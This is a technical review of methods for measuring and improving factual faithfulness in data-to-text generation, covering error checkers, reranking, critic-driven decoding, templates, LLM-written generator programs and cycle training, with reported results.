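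They tried this on 21 computer-written basketball reports, averaging 289 words. Eighteen crowdworkers attempted an entry test that required them to find 70% of the known errors. Four passed, and three of them did the work, finding 418 errors, or about 20 per report. Each report cost around US$30 in pay and fees and took 30 minutes of a researcher's time. In the judge example of Lee and colleagues, a ten-point confidence interval needs about 200 labelled items. Labelling 200 reports at these rates would cost $6,000 and take 100 hours of a researcher's time. WebNLG texts are much shorter and should be far cheaper to label.

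After the researchers corrected annotations that broke the rules, the annotators largely agreed on the type of error (Fleiss' kappa was 0.79, where 1 is perfect). But all three agreed on only 124 of the 184 wrong numbers and 29 of the 80 wrong words. In most disagreements, one annotator had apparently overlooked the error, so a single careful reader is not enough to catch every error.

Thomson and Reiter's protocol counts a statement as an error only if it is false in the real world. To measure faithfulness, it would also have to count true statements as errors when the record does not support them, such as a correct guess at the next opponent. The protocol covers only statements in the text, so annotators would have to list omissions separately.

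Error marking can reveal weaknesses that overall scores do not show. Thomson and Reiter used it to test relation generation, a metric that extracts facts from a text and looks them up in the data. Generators had scored above 90% on this metric in earlier work, but the metric found only 34% of the wrong numbers and 39% of the wrong names. It cannot detect other kinds of error.

### Choosing a checker for a new schema

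| Checker | What it locates | What it needs for a new schema | Tests on a new schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment metric | Omitted facts; only a yes/no answer for additions | A template per property | Backoff template on E2E: false alarms rose from 7 to 66 in 362 correct texts |
| PARENT | Nothing | Human reference texts | None that separates new properties from known ones |
| Data-QuestEval | Questions with missing or wrong answers | Pairs of data and text for training, or a model trained elsewhere | Trained on E2E: little loss on WebNLG, very weak on WikiBio |
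| FactSpotter | Triples that the text doesn't express | Pairs of data and text for training, or a model trained elsewhere | 95% accuracy on unseen properties, with artificial errors |
| XQDT | Omitted, incorrect and extra facts | Data in the form of triples | WebNLG to E2E without loss at 4 and 8 billion parameters; F1 of 69% on KELM |
| LLM judge | Whatever the prompt asks for | Instructions | F1 of 68% on KELM for GPT-5.1; errors marked on QUINTD-1 |
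| Human error marking | The exact words that are wrong | Annotators who know the subject | Basketball reports only |

For short records that convert easily into triples, XQDT's medium-sized versions are a good alternative to writing templates, if someone checks a sample for false alarms. Long JSON records are harder to check this way. Efimov-Zhang and colleagues say their approach doesn't transfer directly to structures whose meaning is spread over many parts, and they tested nothing larger than a few triples. A triple-by-triple check would also report most of a weather record as omitted, as the entailment metric's omission check does. An LLM judge is the only automatic checker in the table with a published test on such records, and human error marking is the only way to find what it misses.

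## What makes texts more faithful on a new schema?

Some remedies need nothing from the new domain because they only check the text as the system writes it. Others need a template for each property, the domain's triples, or a set of human-written examples. Short property descriptions are easy to add but barely helped older models. Song and colleagues trained small models on a larger model's texts, and these made far fewer errors, but the method needs records from each new domain.

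### Comparing the names with a plan

A system can write several versions of a text and keep the best one. *Improving Quality and Efficiency in Plan-based Neural Data-to-Text Generation* (Moryossef, Dagan and Goldberg, 2019) describes a system that does this with a check that needs no trained model. The system makes a plan that fixes which facts share a sentence and in what order the names appear. A neural network turns the plan into sentences and copies the names from it, so a program can compare the order of the names in the text with their order in the plan. The network writes five candidates, and the program keeps the closest match. If none matches exactly, the system tries another plan.

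On WebNLG graphs with familiar names and relations, the network's top candidate matched the plan 98.5% of the time, and at least one of the five did 99.8% of the time. On graphs with unfamiliar ones, the figures were 58.1% and 72.3%. The check could therefore correct many more errors on unfamiliar graphs, but more than a quarter of the time none of the five candidates matched the plan.

The researchers counted errors by hand only in texts from the seen categories (148 texts with 440 facts). An earlier version of the system omitted 6 facts and invented or repeated 3, while the version with the check made none of these errors. Wrong relations fell only from 17 to 14 because the check covers the names but not the words between them, so a text that gave John Blaha's birthplace as his home would pass.

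### Choosing among finished texts with a classifier

A trained classifier can check for more than names. Harkous, Groves and Saffari (2020), in *Have Your Text and Use It Too!*, fine-tuned GPT-2 to write the texts and RoBERTa to label them as accurate or as containing an omission, a repetition, a hallucination or a wrong value. GPT-2 generates up to five complete candidates. The system ranks those labeled accurate first and breaks ties using GPT-2's probabilities.

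The classifier learns from artificial errors. A program deletes the shortest sentence of a human text, repeats a sentence, inserts one from another text, or replaces a name or value with another from the same record. None of these changes alters a relation, so the classifier isn't trained to recognise semantic drift.

Crowdworkers compared 150 WebNLG texts from each version of the system with human-written ones. They judged 80% accurate without the classifier and 84% with it, a difference of six texts. The researchers had raised accuracy more, from 72% to 80%, with a simpler change: labelling each of GPT-2's input words as part of a subject, property or object. These figures pool seen and unseen categories, so they don't show how much either change helps on a new schema.

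### Steering the text word by word

Reranking fails if all the candidates contain the same error. Lango and Dušek (2023), in *Critic-Driven Decoding for Mitigating Hallucinations in Data-to-text Generation*, intervened earlier, while the generator was choosing each word. They trained a classifier, the critic, to estimate whether an unfinished text still matches its data. For each possible next word *w*, the system calculates

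score(w) = λ × ln P(match | data, text so far + w) + ln P(w | data, text so far)

The last term is the generator's usual probability for the word. By Bayes' rule, multiplying it by the critic's probability gives a number proportional to the probability of the word given that the text matches the data. The logarithms turn the product into a sum, and the weight λ sets how much influence the critic has. Lango and Dušek used λ = 0.25 on WebNLG.

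Suppose the text so far is "John E Blaha was born in San", and the generator gives "Diego" a probability of 0.5 and "Antonio" 0.4. The critic gives them 0.1 and 0.9. "Diego" then scores −1.27 and "Antonio" −0.94, so the system writes the correct name. If the generator had given "Diego" 0.7 and "Antonio" 0.2, the scores would be −0.93 and −1.64, and the system would still write "Diego". At this weight, the critic can change the choice only when the generator's probabilities are fairly close.

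The critic needs no training data beyond the generator's own. Every prefix of a human-written text is a positive example. For negative examples, the researchers tried five ways of producing incorrect text and trained a critic with each. The generator was BART, fine-tuned on WebNLG. The table shows the percentage of texts that passed Dušek and Kasner's entailment check, and the errors that five experts found in 100 texts from each version.

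| Negative examples for the critic | Passed, seen categories | Passed, unseen categories | Major hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 88.9% | 78.3% | 40 | 25 |
| Random words | 90.1% | 80.1% | 30 | 20 |
| Random words and sentences | 90.9% | 82.0% | 29 | 27 |
| Likely words from a general language model | 90.0% | 81.1% | 29 | 23 |
| Likely words from the fine-tuned BART | 88.6% | 77.2% | 37 | 26 |
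| Whole texts from the fine-tuned BART | 88.9% | 77.9% | 37 | 26 |

The three successful critics raised the pass rate on unseen categories by 1.8 to 3.7 points, and only the largest gain was statistically significant. The experts counted about ten fewer texts with a major hallucination, a bigger improvement, but their counts combine seen and unseen categories. Without a critic, the experts found a major hallucination in 40 of their 100 texts, while only 16% of the whole test set failed the entailment check.

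Critics trained on the generator's own mistakes did worst, seemingly because their negative examples are unreliable. For a ship whose human description gives its length as "125.8 metres", one negative example is "The A-Rosa Luna is 125.8m", which is correct. A critic trained on such examples learns to reject good paraphrases.

The method makes generation slower, because the critic assesses the five most probable words at every step. It cannot select the right word if that word is not among the five, which may well happen with a rare name on a new schema. On OpenDialKG, a collection of dialogues annotated with triples, only two of the five critics raised the pass rate, one from 74.8% to 79.6% and the other to 75.4%.

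### A template for each property

Templates take more work, but the generator no longer has to interpret property names, which is the difficult step. In Kasner and Dušek's pipeline, general-purpose models order, group and rewrite the templated facts. One of the researchers wrote the templates for all 354 WebNLG properties by hand, without looking at the human texts. The pipeline never trains on WebNLG, so it has no advantage on the categories that appear in other systems' training data.

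The rewriting models trained on 934,000 opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles. A program split each paragraph into short sentences and replaced pronouns with names, so the result resembled filled-in templates. The models learned to turn these sentences back into the original prose. The researchers compared a single model that does everything with versions that first order the sentences, or order and group them. The table shows the errors the researchers found in 100 texts from each.

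| Errors in 100 texts | One step | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebNLG, hallucinations | 28 | 8 | 3 |
| WebNLG, omissions | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| WebNLG, wrongly merged facts | 27 | 36 | 39 |
| E2E, hallucinations | 17 | 1 | 0 |
| E2E, omissions | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| E2E, wrongly merged facts | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With separate steps, hallucinations and omissions almost disappeared, but the pipeline still merged some facts incorrectly. In one example, the data lists Juan Perón's party and describes Alberto Teisaire, an Argentine who held office during Perón's presidency. The pipeline introduced Teisaire and then wrote "He belongs to the Labour Party Argentina", which wrongly assigns Perón's party to Teisaire. Such errors are rare on E2E because all the facts in a record are about the same restaurant.

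The entailment metric's rates show the same order, but less clearly. On WebNLG, the one-step version had an omission rate of 0.071 per fact and a hallucination rate of 0.204 per text, compared with 0.043 and 0.125 for the two-step version. On E2E, the two- and three-step versions both had omission and hallucination rates of 0.001.

Most of the remaining errors come from the rewriting. The filled-in templates alone had no errors according to the metric, but they scored 37 BLEU on WebNLG, compared with about 43 after rewriting and 66 for a strong system trained on the dataset. A developer who can accept stiff, repetitive text could skip the rewriting.

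### Letting a language model write the templates

*ASDOT* (Xiang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) uses GPT-3 instead of a person to write the templates. Given four worked examples, GPT-3 turns one triple from the new data into a sentence for each property. The system then replaces the two names in the sentence with slots and uses this template for every triple with that property. A T5 model combines the sentences, after training on Kasner and Dušek's Wikipedia data and any labelled examples available.

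The table compares ASDOT with plain T5, with T5-large as the writing model in both. Each cell gives T5's score, then ASDOT's.

| Test data | BLEU | PARENT |
|---|---|---|
| WebNLG, unseen categories | 54.0 → 55.7 | 63.8 → 65.9 |
| DART, unseen properties | 46.4 → 50.7 | 50.3 → 55.5 |
| E2E, after training on WebNLG | 33.2 → 35.5 | 60.2 → 60.1 |
| DART tables, after training on WebNLG | 25.9 → 30.4 | 33.5 → 36.6 |

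ASDOT helped most on DART's tables, whose column headers are harder to interpret than WebNLG's edited property names. Plain T5 copied the header when it described a singer as "an associated band/associated musical artist with Bebi Dol", while ASDOT wrote that she "is associated with" Bebi Dol.

ASDOT's advantage over T5-large shrinks quickly as labelled examples are added. On the full WebNLG test set, ASDOT scored 43.3 BLEU with no labelled examples and T5-large scored 10.5. With 100 examples, the scores were 49.4 and 48.7. GPT-3's templates also did slightly better than Kasner and Dušek's hand-written ones (43.3 against 42.0 with no labelled examples), so writing templates by hand brought no measurable benefit on this benchmark.

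Xiang and colleagues had three raters count the facts in 50 WebNLG texts that agreed with the data and those that contradicted it, but didn't report omission or hallucination rates. With 50 training examples, ASDOT averaged 2.37 correct facts and 0.67 contradictions per text, and T5-large averaged 2.22 and 0.72. The differences are small and come from a single test that mixed familiar and new categories.

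The method can fail when a property has several meanings. Xiang and colleagues give the example of "time", which is a release year in (Fearless, time, 2008) and a world record in (100 metres, time, 9.58). With one template per property, a system that sampled the album triple would write "100 metres was released in 9.58". They acknowledge that GPT-3 is given only one triple at a time and may write wrong templates, especially in specialised fields. A wrong template affects every record that uses the property, but a person can find it by reading the list of templates once.

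### Rules written by language models

Lango and Dušek went further in *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch* and had language models write the whole generator as an ordinary Python program. It needs the new domain's triples but no human texts. Five agents divide the work:

1. The test engineer reads the list of properties, with one example triple for each, and invents test inputs until every property has at least three.
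2. The architect designs the program as a list of functions.
3. The software engineer writes the functions one by one.
4. The evaluator runs the program on the tests and asks a language model whether each output is a correct description.
5. The code analyst reads the failures and either sends single functions back for rewriting or asks for a new design.

The cycle repeats until the program passes every test or reaches a limit of 10 rounds for GPT-4.1 and 25 for the open models. The resulting program runs without a language model. Each WebNLG category has its own program, with an average length of 168 lines. GPT-4.1's programs described the whole WebNLG test set in 7 seconds on an ordinary processor, while BART took 249 seconds on a graphics card and Llama 3.3 took 6,360.

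Six experts read texts for 100 WebNLG inputs:

| Texts out of 100 | BART, fine-tuned | Llama 3.3, prompted | GPT-4.1's programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major hallucination | 40 | 5 | 0 |
| Minor hallucination, such as a misspelled name | 22 | 7 | 0 |
| Omission | 25 | 6 | 6 |
| Grammar error or clumsy wording | 20 | 22 | 19 |

The programs can't add a fact from memory, although a badly worded rule could state something false. Finding no hallucinations in 100 texts is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%. BART's results match those in Lango and Dušek's 2023 evaluation exactly on all five types of error, so the researchers may have reused the earlier annotations. Reusing them would not affect the comparison between the programs and Llama.

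Llama 3.3 judged the texts for the altered graphs from the 2024 GEM competition. Each cell gives the percentage of texts with an addition, followed by the percentage with an omission.

| System | WebNLG test set | False facts | Invented facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART, fine-tuned | 51.0, 52.6 | 61.3, 62.2 | 58.0, 59.9 |
| Llama 3.3, prompted | 4.4, 8.0 | 20.9, 8.0 | 1.8, 9.6 |
| GPT-4.1's programs | 2.9, 11.1 | 6.9, 12.8 | 3.6, 9.8 |
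| Qwen 3 235B's programs | 2.6, 4.0 | 7.1, 10.6 | 4.3, 6.6 |

The judge found additions in five times as many of Llama's texts on false facts as on the ordinary test set. The programs' rate also rose, perhaps because the judge counted some false facts as additions, but it stayed at a third of Llama's. On invented facts, prompted Llama made the fewest additions. The programs' texts were less grammatical on false facts. The share of texts whose grammar the judge accepted fell from 73% on WebNLG to 52% for GPT-4.1's programs, while it rose from 75% to 82% for Llama.

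New data can also crash a program. Some failed on the GEM graphs because the dates were in a different format. A program has rules only for the properties on the list that the agents received, so a new property needs another run or a manual edit. Editing seems easy, since two software engineers fixed every omission that the experts had found, nearly always in under five minutes each. The quality of the rules depends on the model that writes them, and the programs written by Llama 3.3 left out a fact in 12.6% of WebNLG texts.

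### A hundred labelled examples

Wang, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Low-Resource Data-to-Text Generation through Cycle Training*, used human texts but needed only 100 of them to match their records. They fine-tuned two T5 models on these pairs, one to write text from data and the other to extract data from text. Then they trained the models on a larger set of records and texts that were not matched with each other, in two alternating steps:

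- The text writer describes a real record *d*, and the extractor trains to recover *d* from the description.
- The extractor turns a real text *t* into data *d̂*, and the text writer trains to recover *t* from *d̂*.

In the second step, training minimises the average over the words of t of

−log p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁, d̂)

where tᵢ is the i-th word. Only one model learns at a time while the other stays fixed. Early on, the extracted data contains many mistakes, which is why the 100 matched pairs matter. Without them, the method reached only 4 BLEU on WSQL, a set of Wikipedia tables with 526 training examples, and with them it reached 25.6.

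Two experts marked errors in 204 texts from WebNLG, E2E and two sets of Wikipedia tables. The table gives the number of errors per 100 input triples.

| Training | Factual errors | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 matched pairs | 8.1 | 14.8 | 21.4 |
| 100 matched pairs, then cycle training | 0.5 | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| All matched pairs | 2.1 | 11.5 | 8.5 |

Cycle training reduced every type of error and did better than training on all the matched pairs. This is plausible because extracted data contains roughly what its text states, whereas a human-written text may add to its record or omit parts of it. But the sample is small, with only 17 texts per system on each dataset if the 204 texts were spread evenly. The experts also didn't count an addition as a hallucination if the human reference contained it, which is more lenient than a strict test of faithfulness.

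The unmatched texts may be the harder requirement to meet. Wang and colleagues trained on half of WebNLG's graphs and varied the share of texts that described those same graphs. Without the initial matched pairs, BLEU was 26.7 when none of the texts described the same graphs, 35.8 when half did and 37.4 when all did, so about half the content should overlap. A shop with both product specifications and product descriptions could meet this condition. A company with a new database and no prose about it could not, so ASDOT or a written program is a better option there.

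### When the same checker chooses and scores the texts

Several of these methods use a checker to select texts. If the same checker then scores the result, the score will rise more than the quality does, because selection removes the errors the checker recognises and keeps the ones it misses.

In Dušek and Kasner's tests, 80 of the 200 human-written E2E texts were faulty. The entailment metric flagged 50 of the faulty texts and 30 correct ones. Discarding every flagged text would leave 120, of which 30 would be faulty. The true error rate would fall from 40% to 25%, but the error rate measured by the metric would be zero.

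Harkous and colleagues found the same effect. The table gives the share of accurate texts before and after their classifier reranked the candidates, as judged first by the classifier itself and then by crowdworkers. ViGGO consists of dialogue about video games, and LDC2017T10 pairs sentences with graphs of their meaning.

| Dataset | Classifier | Crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| WebNLG | 81.4% → 91.7% | 80.0% → 84.0% |
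| LDC2017T10 | 70.5% → 81.8% | 77.3% → 78.0% |
| ViGGO | 92.8% → 97.2% | 82.7% → 86.0% |
| Cleaned E2E | 99.0% → 99.3% | 90.7% → 92.0% |

The classifier's scores showed a gain of 11 points on LDC2017T10, but crowdworkers found a difference of one text in 150. The best earlier system for ViGGO had chosen its texts with a pattern-matching script. That script rated 90.9% of the earlier system's texts as accurate, compared with 74.5% for Harkous and colleagues' system. Their own classifier rated their system higher, at 97.2% against 92.8%. Each system beat the other on the checker that had selected its texts. The researchers point out this bias in the script's scores but still use their classifier's scores as evidence that their system is more accurate. The classifier agrees with experts more often than the script does, but that doesn't remove the bias.

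Filtering the training data with a metric can also improve that metric's score without making the texts much more faithful. When Kasner and Dušek filtered theirs with the entailment check, the hallucination rate it measured halved, but the counts made by hand hardly changed. The rule-writing experiments have the same weakness because Llama 3.3 decided which programs passed their tests, judged the finished texts and was one of the competing systems. The experts' reading of 100 texts is therefore much stronger evidence than the judge's percentages. Critic-driven decoding has less of this problem because the critic and the entailment metric are different models trained on different data.

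Correcting for a checker's known error rates does not give a valid score for texts selected by that same checker. If the checker has discarded every text it flags, the flagged rate is zero whatever the true error rate is. With the recall of 0.625 and false-alarm rate of 0.25 measured on the E2E texts before selection, the correction gives (0 − 0.25) ÷ (0.625 − 0.25), an impossible error rate of −67%. Measuring the true rate requires someone to read a sample of the selected texts, or at least a different checker that wasn't used to select them.
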